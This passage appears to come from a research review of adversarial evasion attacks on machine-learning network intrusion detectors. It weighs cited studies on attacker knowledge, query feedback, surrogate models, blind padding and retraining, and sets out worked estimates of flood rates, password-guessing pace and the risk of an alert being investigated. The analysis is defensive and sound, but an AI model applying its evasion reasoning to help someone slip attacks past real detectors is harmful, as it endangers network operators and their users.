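An attacker can slow a scan down, but skipping targets makes it less useful. Checking 1,000 ports on each of 200 machines takes 200,000 probes, or about 33 minutes at 100 probes per second. At one probe every ten seconds, the same scan takes 23 days, and some of the early results will be out of date by the end. An attacker who probes only half the ports finishes sooner but may miss a port they need.

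Command traffic can be altered the most without disrupting the attack. If an infected machine checks for commands once an hour instead of once a minute, each command waits half an hour on average, which matters little unless many machines have to act at the same moment. Padding the messages has almost no effect on the attack. Botnets are therefore a favourable case for evasion experiments, and results on them may not apply to floods or scans.

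Exfiltration also tolerates delay, but padding is a greater burden because it adds to an already large transfer. Sending 600 megabytes at a tenth of the earlier rate takes 100 minutes instead of ten, and adding one byte of padding for every stolen byte doubles that to 200 minutes.

### The cost of guessing slowly

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 passwords that includes the right one. Trying the whole list takes about 83 minutes at one guess every 0.5 seconds, and about 83 hours at one guess every 30 seconds.

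| Time between guesses | Time to try all 10,000 | Share of the list tried in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 83 minutes | 100% |
| 5 s | 14 hours | 100% |
| 30 s | 83 hours | 29% |

A patient attacker gets in at any of these speeds. An attacker who has only one day has a 29% chance of success at the slowest speed, if the right password is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Attackers usually try common passwords first, so slowing down would probably reduce their chances by less than this suggests. To restore the original speed, an attacker would need to control sixty machines, each guessing every 30 seconds. Even that would not help against a server that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, whichever machines send them.

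The attack still succeeds but takes longer, so whether it counts as working is partly a matter of degree. A rule that an altered attack must stay fully effective could exclude an attacker who guesses passwords slowly, even though that attacker ends up with the same access as one who guesses quickly.

Slowing down the guesses may not change what the model receives. If every guess opens a new connection, the 30-second wait falls between flows and each flow's record stays the same. The wait affects the features only if several guesses share a connection or the detector compares flows with one another. An experimenter who lengthens a flow's duration in a table to represent slower guessing has therefore assumed that the guessing program makes several guesses per connection.

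### A flood that sends fewer packets

In *Investigating Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems in SDNs* (2019), Aiken and Scott-Hayward attacked a flood detector in a software-defined network, where a central controller directs the switches. According to Hashemi and Keller, the attack changed the flood by enlarging the packets' payloads, lowering the packet rate, and forging traffic with the source and destination reversed. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%.

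Apruzzese and colleagues call this a "complete and realistic" scenario. The attacker knew some of the features but had no access to the detector or its training data. Any attacker with a foothold in the network could easily make the changes, and the detector was trained on a fairly recent dataset, CIC-IDS2017. These are good reasons to believe that an attacker could send the traffic, but they do not establish that the slower flood still stopped the service. Neither account reports measuring the service during the altered attack, and a detection rate does not show whether the attack stopped it.

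Whether the flood still works depends on which resource it is meant to exhaust. Suppose it originally sends 10,000 packets per second of 100 bytes each, and the attacker changes this to 2,000 packets per second of 500 bytes each. Both versions carry one megabyte per second, so the change doesn't weaken a flood meant to fill the victim's network link. But the packet rate falls by four fifths, and so does the strength of a flood meant to overload a machine that can handle only so many packets per second.

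Slowing a flood can also make it fail abruptly, whereas password guessing at half speed only takes twice as long. Some floods work by opening connections and leaving them unfinished until the server has no room for new ones. A server might have room for 1,000 unfinished connections and drop each after 60 seconds. An attacker opening 20 connections per second would need 1,200 places, so the server would fill up and turn visitors away. At 10 per second, the attacker would occupy only 600 places, and visitors could still connect.

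The forged reverse packets carry the victim's address as their source and travel away from the victim, so they alter the detector's measurements but don't add to the victim's load or make up for the lower rate. An attacker could preserve the harm by using more machines, each sending less, to keep the total rate up, but the experimenter would then have to count the extra machines among the resources the attack requires.

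Lowering the detection rate to 70% may not be enough for a flood to succeed. If the rate is measured per flow, a flood of thousands of flows still sets off thousands of alerts, and the operators will know that they are under attack. If the network blocks every flow it detects and the flows are equal in size, 30% of the altered flood gets through. If the attacker has also halved the packet rate, the server receives 15% of the original rate. That is far more than the 0.1% that would have got past the detector without the alterations, but it may be too little to do harm.

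### How often researchers check for harm

In their 2023 survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, He, Kim and Asghar write that existing attacks "lack a comprehensive evaluation of the maliciousness of the adversarial examples" (quoted by elShehaby and Matrawy).

Apruzzese and colleagues, whose own survey runs to March 2021, observe that a large number of papers verify whether the altered samples keep their integrity and malicious logic. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two are compatible if most of the checks are indirect. Few of the attacks in that survey changed real traffic, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that attacks on features need extra steps to verify that the malicious logic survives. An experimenter might, for instance, leave alone the features that seem essential to an attack, but this is a much weaker check than running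 the attack and watching what happens to the victim.

The criticism prompted elShehaby and Matrawy to review attacks published since 2022 to see whether they had become more practical. They answer no in the title of their March 2026 draft, but "impractical" there covers several different objections, so their conclusion doesn't show how many papers test whether the altered traffic still does harm.

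Some papers from 2026 measure how closely the altered traffic resembles real traffic. For their NetDiffuser attack, Kumar and colleagues judged the generated records by whether they follow the distribution of real data, cover its variety, and differ from the records already in it. These are sensible criteria for synthetic data, but meeting them doesn't show that the attack still works, since a new record of a harmless download could meet all three. NetDiffuser also works on flow features, so someone would have to construct matching packets before testing them on a server.

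*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a study of attacks on networks of internet-connected devices, found that the average change in flow duration on one dataset ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, and from 0.32 to 1.05 seconds for distributed floods. The paper presents such small changes as enough to evade detection while preserving the traffic's overall structure.

The effect of a one-second delay depends on the flow. Adding 1.05 seconds to a ten-minute connection makes almost no difference, but adding it to a flow that sends ten packets in 0.1 seconds cuts the rate from 100 packets per second to about nine. The flood as a whole may keep its strength if the attacker runs more of these flows at once, but a table of average durations doesn't show whether that happens.

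*PLAA* (2026), an attack that works on individual packets, comes closer to testing whether the altered traffic still carries out the attack. It compares the altered traffic with the original in length, timing and rate, and the rate score measures whether the traffic is still fast enough for the kind of attack. The comparison covers six detectors and five simulated attack types, including slow denial of service and password guessing. It includes only altered traffic that evaded detection, which is the right group to examine because an attacker needs traffic that both evades detection and still works.

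Even so, the rate an attack needs depends on its target. The flood of ten unfinished connections per second fails against the server with 1,000 places but would succeed against one with 500. *PLAA* also reports its scores as averages, which can hide failures. If half the altered attacks keep their full rate and the other half stop almost completely, the average is about the same as if all of them ran at half their full rate.

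### Testing against a live target

Homoliak and colleagues ran a direct test in a virtual network, using one machine to attack several vulnerable ones. The targeted services included a web application server, two databases, a file-sharing service and a Windows system service. At least three of the attacks began by guessing passwords from a list. An attack succeeded if it let the attacker run commands on the target.

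The researchers repeated the attacks under 17 settings that disturbed delivery, and discarded any combination of attack and setting that could make the attack fail. Their tool could also undo an attack's effects on the target, so a run did not have to start with a machine that an earlier run had compromised. They recorded the traffic as it crossed the network and computed the features from the recordings, so the backward features came from the victim's real replies rather than from edits made by hand.

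The altered attacks reduced the detection rates of five classifiers by 7.8% to 66.8%. These figures are more convincing than a similar drop on a feature table because the attacks still worked. However, the targets were old, including Windows XP and virtual machines built to be vulnerable, because the researchers had trouble finding newer software with known flaws. The results show that exploits can still work when their delivery is badly disrupted, but not how often attacks on current systems would.

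A pass-or-fail test also doesn't measure how much the alteration slows the attack. One setting delayed packets by eight seconds. If a guessing program waits for each reply before trying again, that delay alone stretches 10,000 guesses to more than 22 hours. An experimenter who records only that the attacker eventually got in would treat this attack as equal to the original, which took 83 minutes.

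To test an altered flood, the experimenter needs a running service and some ordinary users, simulated if necessary. A reasonable measure is the share of the users' requests that the server answers within a few seconds, measured with no attack, with the original flood and with the altered one. The experimenter should set the threshold for success beforehand, for example that at least half of the requests fail. Almost any flood slows a server slightly, so someone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the altered flood meets.

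A study also has to measure evasion and harm in the same runs. Suppose 80 of 100 altered attacks evade the detector, and 50 of the 100 still harm the target. The number that do both could be from 30 to 50. If the changes that best hide an attack also weaken it most, as seems likely for floods, the true number will be near the lower end. Discarding failed attacks before measuring evasion, as Homoliak and colleagues did, gives the detection rate for attacks that work. The number discarded matters too, because a change that ruins nine in ten attacks is of little use to an attacker even if the tenth evades detection.

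### Slowing the attacker down can be a success for the defence

A detector that slow attacks can evade may still be useful because it forces attackers to slow down. *PLAA* found that longer gaps between packets help an attack evade detection but can greatly reduce its speed. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that testing a detector with occasional traffic over days or weeks lengthens the attacker's campaign, raises its cost and gives defenders more chances to notice it.

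Slowing the attack helps the defender most against floods, because their harm depends on speed. If the only floods that get past the detector are too weak to disturb the server, the attacker gains nothing by evading it. Slowing helps less against password guessing, but three extra days may be long enough for the user to change the password or for an administrator to see the failed logins in the server's own records. An exploit that needs a few dozen packets is delayed by only seconds or minutes, and a botnet's command traffic is barely affected.

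The extra time is useful only if somebody or something else can use it to respond. If the network detector was the only protection, nobody knows that the guessing is under way, and the attacker still breaks in, after 83 hours instead of 83 minutes.

The delay also may not require a learned model. A fixed rule that allows two guesses per minute on each account imposes the same 30-second gap and needs no training data. To show that a learned detector improves on this rule, an experimenter would have to compare how much each slows the same attack when both produce the same number of false alarms.

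## What the attacker can know and observe about the detector

An attacker may be able to send traffic that evades a detector and still does harm, yet have no way to find out which traffic would work. In an earlier example, malware needed a delay of 1.7 seconds, which the experimenter had calculated from the model's gradient. An outsider could find that delay by knowing how the detector works, or by sending traffic and learning how the detector classifies it. An attacker may have either of these advantages without the other.

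### Knowledge and feedback

The invented detector from earlier raises an alert when a flow's byte rate is 500 bytes per second or more, so the seven-packet flow, at 600 bytes per second, triggers it. Suppose the attacker wants to slow the flow only as much as needed to avoid an alert.

| What the attacker has | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The trained model | The exact limit of 500 |
| The list of features | That the byte rate may matter, but not the limit |
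| The training data | An approximate limit, from a similar model trained on the same data |
| Verdicts on the attacker's own flows | The limit, by trial and error |

An attacker who can see the detector's verdicts can try 300 bytes per second, then 450, then 525, and keep halving the range that contains the limit. After six verdicts the range is less than ten bytes per second wide, and two of the six flows have raised alerts. The search is quick because the detector uses only one feature and the attacker knows which. A real model combines dozens of features, so the search usually takes many more attempts.

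Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker will obtain the trained model or its training data. A company that builds its own detector keeps both on well-protected machines that few other machines can reach. If the company buys a detector, the vendor holds the training data, and even the customer sees little more than the alerts. An attacker would have to break into the vendor, which is even harder but could expose every customer.

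Features are easier to guess, because all these detectors work from packets or summaries of them. Apruzzese and colleagues think an expert attacker will probably guess some of the features but struggle to learn all of them. Even a stolen training set might not reveal the full list, since some organisations store raw packets and compute the features later.

elShehaby and Matrawy are more sceptical. They point out that an attacker also needs to know how the detector preprocesses its features, and they object to papers that call an attack "black-box" while giving the attacker the complete feature list. There is less disagreement here than it seems. Guessing that duration matters tells the attacker what to vary, but not in which direction or by how much, and the attacker would need feedback to find out.

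### Two obstacles to getting feedback

Researchers call a detector an oracle if an attacker can submit inputs and observe its verdicts. Apruzzese and colleagues identify two obstacles to using a NIDS this way.

Every query an attacker sends to the detector is itself suspicious traffic. To test a variant of an attack, the attacker has to send it across the monitored network, where the NIDS or another defence may detect it. A burst of queries can also set off simple statistical alarms, so a careful attacker sends few and spreads them out.

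The attacker's risk of being flagged grows quickly with the number of queries. If the detector flags each query independently with probability q, the chance that n queries all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one half, the chance that ten queries all pass is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

| Share of queries flagged | All 10 pass | All 50 pass | All 100 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
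| 50% | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |

An attacker usually sends small variations on the same flow, so real queries are not independent. If one passes, the next probably will too, which makes the chance that all ten pass higher than the figure in the table. But an attacker who expects a query to pass learns little when it does. To find where the detector's classification changes, the attacker has to send some traffic that it flags.

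An alert also doesn't mean anyone catches the attacker. Suppose the operators investigate 2% of alerts, chosen at random. If ten queries raise five alerts, the chance that at least one alert is investigated is about 10%. If fifty queries raise 25 alerts, it is about 40%. An attacker might accept the smaller risk.

The second obstacle is that alerts go to the administrators' console, where the attacker can't see them. An outsider has to wait for someone to read the alert and take action that affects the outsider's traffic. This may take a long time or never happen, so an attacker who sees no response can't easily tell whether the detector raised an alert.

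Suppose the attacker sends 1,000 queries, half of which raise alerts, and the operators visibly react to 2% of those alerts. The attacker sees ten reactions. Of the 990 queries that get no reaction, 500 passed, which is 50.5%. The attacker would have put the chance of passing at 50% before sending a query, so the attacker learns almost nothing from seeing no reaction.

More attentive operators would give the attacker better information. If they reacted to 90% of alerts, a query that drew no reaction would have evaded the detector 91% of the time. But the attacker would get through ten queries without a reaction only about 0.25% of the time. When people handle the alerts, querying is therefore safer if they react less often, but the attacker also learns less from it.

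### Three ways to see the verdict

Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker could observe the detector's verdicts more directly.

Some networks automatically block the traffic that the NIDS detects. An attacker who controls an infected machine inside the network and a server outside it can check which messages arrive. Apruzzese and colleagues note that such blocking is common, but the attacker has to know that it depends on the NIDS and applies to the kind of traffic being sent. A message might also go missing because a firewall rule stopped it or the packet was lost. If the network blocks the infected machine altogether, later messages won't arrive, however the model would have classified them.

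An attacker could also gain access to the detector's logs or console, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider this unlikely because normally only the administrator can open them. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker with enough control to read the detector's inputs and outputs could use simple trial and error instead of gradients, and that this is no longer a machine-learning problem. Their argument is convincing for an attacker who controls the whole system, but an attacker with a stolen password might see only the alerts. That attacker would still have to find traffic the model misclassifies, for example by trial and error.

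The attacker could also buy the same commercial product and test it privately. This removes both obstacles, since nobody is watching and the attacker owns the console. But the attacker must first learn which product the target uses, then pay for it and build a network like the target's. Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would manage this, and unusual settings at the target could still make the results misleading. The copy would be least useful if the product learns from each customer's own traffic, because the two models would then differ. Open-source detectors raise a similar problem, since anyone can download the program but not the model an organisation has trained with it.

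Researchers have often ignored these difficulties. In the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, many papers that used the NIDS as an oracle set no limit on queries. In the papers that did set a limit, the attacks needed tens to hundreds of queries.

### A classifier on the attacker's own computer

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) studied the classifier that Google's Chrome browser used to warn users about phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Attackers could query the classifier freely because it ran on each user's computer. Anyone could create a page, open it in Chrome and see whether a warning appeared.

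According to Apruzzese and colleagues, researchers attacked a phishing detector whose code they couldn't read and whose features they didn't know in advance. By testing pages, they worked out its algorithm, its parameters and its most important features. They then disguised a phishing page so that its maliciousness score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

This attack was carried out on a widely used product with real pages, so it is good evidence that hiding a model's code does little if attackers can test the model as often as they like. It is weaker evidence about a NIDS, which normally runs on a separate machine and reports to someone other than the attacker. The closest equivalent is an attacker who has bought a copy of the detector.

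Google later added an image classifier to Chrome's phishing detector. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, report that their altered pages bypassed it completely while still looking convincing. Their experiment doesn't show how much of this weakness came from the model and how much from running it on users' machines.

Even local testing may leave traces. Pourmohamad and colleagues (2024) studied how Chrome shares detected phishing data with Google's servers, and report that these detections feed into a blocklist that most major browsers use. An attacker who tests pages carelessly could therefore get them blocked before using them in an attack.

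### A botnet attack that relied on verdicts

Wu, Fang and colleagues, in *Evading Machine Learning Botnet Detection Models via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tested how well an attacker could evade a detector while seeing only its verdicts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The program altered the timing and size of botnet traffic, submitted the result to a detector, and saw whether the detector classified it as benign or malicious. The allowed changes were meant to keep the botnet working.

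Apruzzese and colleagues report that the altered traffic evaded detection in almost 80% of cases and that the attack needed only dozens of queries. The attacker knew nothing about the model or its training data, but guessed that the detector analysed flows and guessed which features it might use. Because the program changed packets, many of the objections to editing a feature table do not apply.

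However, the attacker received a correct verdict on every attempt. Botnets fit the first of the three exceptions fairly well, since the attacker runs both the infected machine and its controller and can see which messages get through. If the network doesn't block traffic automatically, the attacker doesn't get this feedback, and the 80% is weak evidence of what they could achieve.

Apruzzese and colleagues think a few dozen queries are unlikely to make the security staff investigate. This may be right, but a search like this tends to raise more alerts than random testing because it starts from traffic that the detector catches. If it stops at the first success, every query before the last has been flagged, so thirty queries mean 29 alerts from the same machine. At the 2% investigation rate used above, the chance that staff investigate at least one of them is about 44%. An attacker would also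 have to count the verdicts the program needs while it is learning.

Apruzzese and colleagues rate this attack as realistic but less feasible than the altered flood by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, which needed no feedback.

### Inferring the detector's behaviour from side signals

An attacker who can't see the detector's verdicts might look for indirect signs of how it is reacting. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) propose measuring response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They made small random changes to traffic and recorded when these measurements shifted abruptly, then used statistical tests to find which traffic features best explained the shifts.

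The tests picked out duration, bytes per second, packets per second and the total number of packets. When the researchers altered these features, the accuracy of a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it detected fell from 97% to 44%.

Whether an outsider could take these measurements depends largely on how the network is built. A passive sensor works on a copy of the traffic, so even if it processes packets slowly or drops them, the originals still reach the server on time. An attacker who times the server's responses therefore learns nothing about the sensor. Processor and memory use are measured inside the sensor's machine, and Ennaji and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would read them.

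An attacker might in principle notice the delay that an inline sensor adds to packets, but variation in other delays on the path would make it hard to measure. Suppose the sensor takes 0.2 milliseconds longer to inspect one version of a packet than another, and ordinary delays vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The standard error of the difference between two averages of n packets each is 10√(2/n) milliseconds. For the 0.2-millisecond difference to be twice this error, the attacker needs about 20,000 packets of each version. Sending that many would remove the method's supposed main advantage, which is that it requires little interaction with the detector.

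Even accurate measurements would show the sensor's workload, not how it classified the traffic. Almost any program that processes traffic has more work to do when there are more packets and bytes. The four features that Ennaji and colleagues identified all describe how long traffic lasts or how much of it there is, so the tests might have picked out the same features if the sensor had only counted packets and never classified them.

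The fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of evasion here. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, dropped from 97% to 48%. If the detector had missed more attacks but raised the same number of false alarms, precision would have stayed near 94%. The experiment therefore seems to have altered benign flows as well, which an attacker would have no reason to do. The algorithm for the final attack also adds a separate amount to each chosen feature, so packets per second may no longer equal total packets divided by duration.

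To test whether a defender would notice the method, Ennaji and colleagues used an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. It found only 16% of the altered traffic, but a network may have several other defences.

elShehaby and Matrawy count side signals among the few potentially practical routes to evasion. They add that the signals vary with network load and hardware, and that collecting them requires long access to the network, which makes discovery more likely. The method seems most plausible for an attacker who already has a program running on the sensor's machine or on hardware that it shares. For an outsider facing a passive sensor, there is little reason to think it would work.

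### A model that changes every day

Information about a detector can go out of date. Network traffic changes over time, so an organisation may retrain its model regularly, and an attacker who spends a week studying one version may then face another. An attacker who sends fifty queries six hours apart needs about twelve days, and if the organisation retrains daily, the verdicts will come from about a dozen different models.

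elShehaby and Matrawy tested how much retraining weakens an attack that relies on old information. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is divided by day, and three models: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a linear support vector machine (SVM). Each day, they retrained the models on a random sample of that day's data and the data from earlier days. Keeping some older data reduces the risk that a model forgets what it learned before.

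The attacker had full access to the first day's model and used its gradients to run FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. The researchers then compared how these attacks affected that model and versions retrained once and twice. The table shows the PGD results.

| Model | Measure | No attack | Current information | One day old | Two days old |
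|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Neural network | Attacks detected | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| CNN | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| CNN | Attacks detected | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| SVM | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| SVM | Attacks detected | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the attacker's information about the detector was a day old, all three models recovered to more than 90% accuracy under every attack. The new training data contained no adversarial examples, so retraining that an organisation might do anyway had a large effect.

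Accuracy gives an incomplete picture, though, because the researchers altered benign flows as well as malicious ones. For the CNN, most of the original drop in accuracy came from false alarms, and the model still detected 92% of attacks. After retraining, the ordinary neural network's accuracy looked good, but it still missed 10.4% of attack flows on the second day and 13.9% on the third, compared with almost none before the attack. The older information was slightly more useful to the attacker than the newer.

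elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that, against a constantly changing model, carefully calculated changes become comparable to random noise. The neural network's results don't establish this, because the experiment didn't measure how many flows random changes of the same size would have got past it.

The SVM's complete recovery is surprising. A linear model has one weight per feature, and FGSM moves each feature according to the sign of its weight. If most of the signs had survived retraining, the old attack should still have partly worked. The dataset may partly explain the recovery. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, different kinds of network attack took place on different days, so each retraining could add attacks the model had never seen. On a real network, traffic may change little from one day to the next, so retraining might change the model less.

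Retraining each model on the same data with a different random starting point would have been a useful control. If the old attack had failed against that model too, the protection would have come from training a new model and not from the new day's data. The experiment covered only three days, and its attacks edited feature vectors directly. elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately chose this powerful attacker because they reasoned that a defence that works against it should also work against weaker ones. But they expect retraining to make little difference to blind changes, which don't rely on the model's gradients.

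An update can also create new weaknesses. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) examines "negative flips", which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. It shows that these occur with adversarial examples too, even when the new model is more robust on average. Suppose an old detector catches 700 of 1,000 altered attack flows and its replacement catches 900. The replacement might catch 250 of the 300 flows that used to get through but miss 50 that the old detector caught. An attacker who kept a list of failed attempts could try them again after the update.

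Angioni and colleagues worked with image classifiers, and their attacks used current knowledge of each model, so their results don't contradict the retraining experiment. But the results show that an improvement in the average can hide new failures. To limit these failures, Angioni and colleagues propose training the new model on adversarial examples while requiring it to stay robust on the ones the old model handled correctly.

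Regular retraining might also let an attacker inside the network influence the model, because some of the attacker's traffic may end up in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this would be reliable, since the attacker can't tell which traffic the organisation has used.

### How far secrecy protects a detector

The usual reply to these objections, which Pierazzi and colleagues also relied on, is that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key, because a company can replace a stolen key much faster and more cheaply than a cipher.

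A detector's design is a poor secret by this standard, because attackers can guess many of its features, buy some products, and learn about others from documentation or former employees. Retraining is the closest equivalent to changing the key, but a new model usually resembles the old one. In the retraining experiment, the neural network still missed more than a tenth of the altered attacks.

Some detectors may appear robust only because their gradients give an attacker little information. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 neural network configurations against three gradient-based attacks (FGSM, PGD and BIM). A network with one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU activation did best. Even when large changes to the input were allowed, fewer than 30% of attacks fooled it, while more than half fooled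 deeper networks that had trained on adversarial examples. The researchers attribute much of ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. ReLU's output is flat for negative inputs, so the gradient there is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. However, inputs that evade the detector may still exist, and an attacker who can query the model might find them without using its gradient. The three attacks in the experiment wouldn't reveal this.

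These are good reasons to test a detector against a well-informed attacker and fix the weaknesses found. But the success rate in such a test doesn't predict what an ordinary outsider would achieve. elShehaby and Matrawy, for example, assume full access to the model in their experiments, but describe real detectors as "neither exposed nor queryable by outsiders".

The reply also answers the objection about secret designs much better than the one about missing feedback. Once a feature list leaks, every attacker can use it for as long as the detector keeps those features. Verdicts are harder to leak because an attacker needs a new one for each change they test. A company can publish its entire design and still keep its alerts private, although publishing the trained model would let attackers test it on their own machines. Automatic blocking weakens this protection by showing attackers which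 traffic the detector caught, but it also stops that traffic, which probably matters more to the defender.

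## How well attacks built under realistic limits perform

An attacker who cannot see a detector's verdicts can still train a stand-in model, change traffic blindly or run the attack program with different settings. Researchers have tried all three methods on network traffic rather than feature tables, and each method got some attacks past some detectors. Success rates range from zero to more than 99%, depending heavily on the detector.

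### Searching for packets with a stand-in model

Han and colleagues gave their attacker a recording of malicious traffic but no access to the detector's model or verdicts. In one version, the attacker knows the detector's features and can run the same feature extractor. In the other, the attacker knows some or none of the features and fills the gaps with features that such detectors commonly use.

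The attack has two stages. First, a pair of neural networks learns from malicious and benign traffic. One network produces feature vectors, and the other acts as the surrogate by learning to tell them from benign ones. The result is a target vector f*, which the surrogate classifies as benign and which lies close to the features of the original attack. No packets need to exist for f*. The second stage searches for packets whose features come as near to it as possible:

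minimise L(E′(t̂), f*) over t̂ in M(t),

where L measures distance, E′ is the attacker's feature extractor and M(t) is the set of permitted alterations to the original traffic t. The detector only ever receives features extracted from packets, so the feature identities hold without any repair. The permitted alterations change the gaps between packets and insert extra packets that the victim should ignore. In the main tests, the attacker could add at most one packet for every two original ones and take at most five times as long.

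This method relies on nearby feature vectors being reachable with little overhead. Han and colleagues tested that assumption on 100,000 pairs of malicious and target vectors, and found that the distance in features had a correlation of 0.87 with the overhead in delay and extra packets. However, they counted only pairs for which the search had covered more than 70% of the distance, so the correlation does not cover nearby targets that no permitted traffic can approach.

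The main detector in the tests was Kitsune, which computes statistics on the size, number and timing of recent packets and uses autoencoders to learn what normal traffic looks like. The table shows the percentage of originally detected malicious packets that Kitsune no longer flagged after the attack.

| Attack | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan by botnet malware | 99.4 | 98.8 | 83.5 |
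| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 98.7 | 98.6 | 82.7 |
| Port scan | 97.7 | 72.7 | 35.6 |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5 | 68.8 | 53.2 |
| Password guessing | 71.8 | 52.4 | 49.5 |
| Distributed flood | 55.9 | 41.2 | 33.1 |

These figures are strong evidence that attackers can still evade detection under realistic limits. Even an attacker who knew none of the features hid at least 33% of the packets in every case. Small differences probably mean little, since an attacker who knew three quarters of the features did slightly better on the device-discovery flood (82.6%) than one who knew them all.

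An attack can still be noticed even if a high percentage of its packets are hidden. Kitsune originally flagged about 7,400 of the 8,079 malicious packets in the botnet test. If it still flags 0.58% of those, about 43 packets raise alerts, not counting any alerts on the inserted packets. That is much better for the attacker than thousands of alerts, but at the 2% investigation rate used earlier, there is still about a 58% chance that staff look into at least one of the 43.

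### The detector matters as much as the attack

Han and colleagues repeated two of the attacks against six classifiers, using either Kitsune's packet features or CICFlowMeter's flow features. The attacker knew the features in every case. The table again shows what percentage of the originally detected malicious traffic evaded detection.

| Classifier | Botnet, packet features | Botnet, flow features | Flood, packet features | Flood, flow features |
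|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 99.4 | 38.9 | 55.9 | 32.0 |
| Logistic regression | 54.7 | 40.7 | 70.6 | 36.8 |
| Decision tree | 60.4 | 30.8 | 69.9 | 35.6 |
| Support vector machine | 40.3 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 40.9 |
| Neural network | 45.2 | 38.8 | 50.6 | 50.4 |
| Isolation forest | 33.6 | 37.3 | 17.7 | 26.0 |

The 99.4% is an outlier. For botnet traffic, the median over the six classifiers is about 50% with packet features and 39% with flow features. Han and colleagues suggest that Kitsune does badly because it divides its features into groups, each with its own autoencoder, so an attacker who shifts a few features can disturb many groups. In their tests, the 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups.

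They also conclude from the botnet results that traditional models are more robust than deep neural networks. Apart from Kitsune's results, the table gives little support for this, since the ordinary neural network resisted the botnet attack better than logistic regression did with either set of features. Flow features helped most classifiers but made the support vector machine much worse on botnet traffic. Four of the six flow-based detectors missed more than a quarter of the flood before anyone altered it, so it is doubtful that they represent a detector an organisation would choose to deploy.

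Defenders can also use the attack to find weak features. When Han and colleagues removed the 20% of Kitsune's features that scored worst for robustness, the evasion rate fell by more than 50% in most cases, while F1 changed by no more than 5%.

### Where the attacker's training data comes from

A surrogate resembles the real detector only if the two learn from similar traffic. Han and colleagues say that the attacker collects benign traffic from a network it controls, but in their experiments this traffic appears to have come from the same datasets as the test traffic. Even the attacker who knows none of the detector's features therefore has a good sample of the target network's normal traffic. An outsider who trained the surrogate on traffic from a different network might do worse.

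The same issue arises for the botnet attack in *Adv-Bot* (Debicha, 2023). The attacker captures traffic from infected machines, trains surrogate models on it and alters the botnet's communication to fool those models, without querying the detector. The attacker may change only a flow's duration, number of packets and number of bytes. A botnet operator can adjust all three, especially with control of both endpoints.

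Debicha's doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), which includes this work, describes a function that updates the dependent features whenever the attacker changes a modifiable one. This resembles Zaro's repair step and is weaker evidence than building the packets and extracting their features. The experiments used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and the botnet traffic dataset CTU-13, with separate models for the attacker and the defender. The thesis concludes that malicious traffic can evade such detectors through small, specially crafted changes.

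elShehaby and Matrawy include *Adv-Bot* among the most practical attacks they found, but object that it gives the attacker half of the target's training data. They argue that nobody could obtain so much labelled traffic by listening on a network. The objection seems right about the labels and about other people's attacks, which an infected machine has little chance of observing. It is less convincing about benign traffic, because the infected machine produces some itself and may see its neighbours' as well.

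The exact share may matter less than the data's common origin. If an experimenter splits one benchmark between attacker and defender, both get traffic from the same machines, weeks and attack programs, even if they share no records. A harder test would train the surrogate on one network's traffic and attack a detector trained on another's. Until someone runs that test, success rates from a split benchmark are best read as estimates for an attacker who already has a foothold in the target's network.

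### Changes made without any model

Blind changes require no training data. Han and colleagues tried two as baselines, spreading packets out in time and duplicating some of them. Against Kitsune, the better of the two hid 63.3% of the originally detected botnet packets, compared with 99.4% for the guided search. Against the other five classifiers with the same features, neither baseline hid more than 15%. With flow features, the better baseline hid between 0% and 22.2%. Results for an attacker with no information can therefore vary widely between detectors.

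Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) studied in more depth random padding, the blind attack used in the Perturb-ability Score tests described earlier. In this attack, malware on a machine inside an organisation adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets. The study covered 48 detectors in two settings, one lasting eight days and the other four years. The longer setting allows for concept drift, where traffic changes over time until a trained model no longer fits it.

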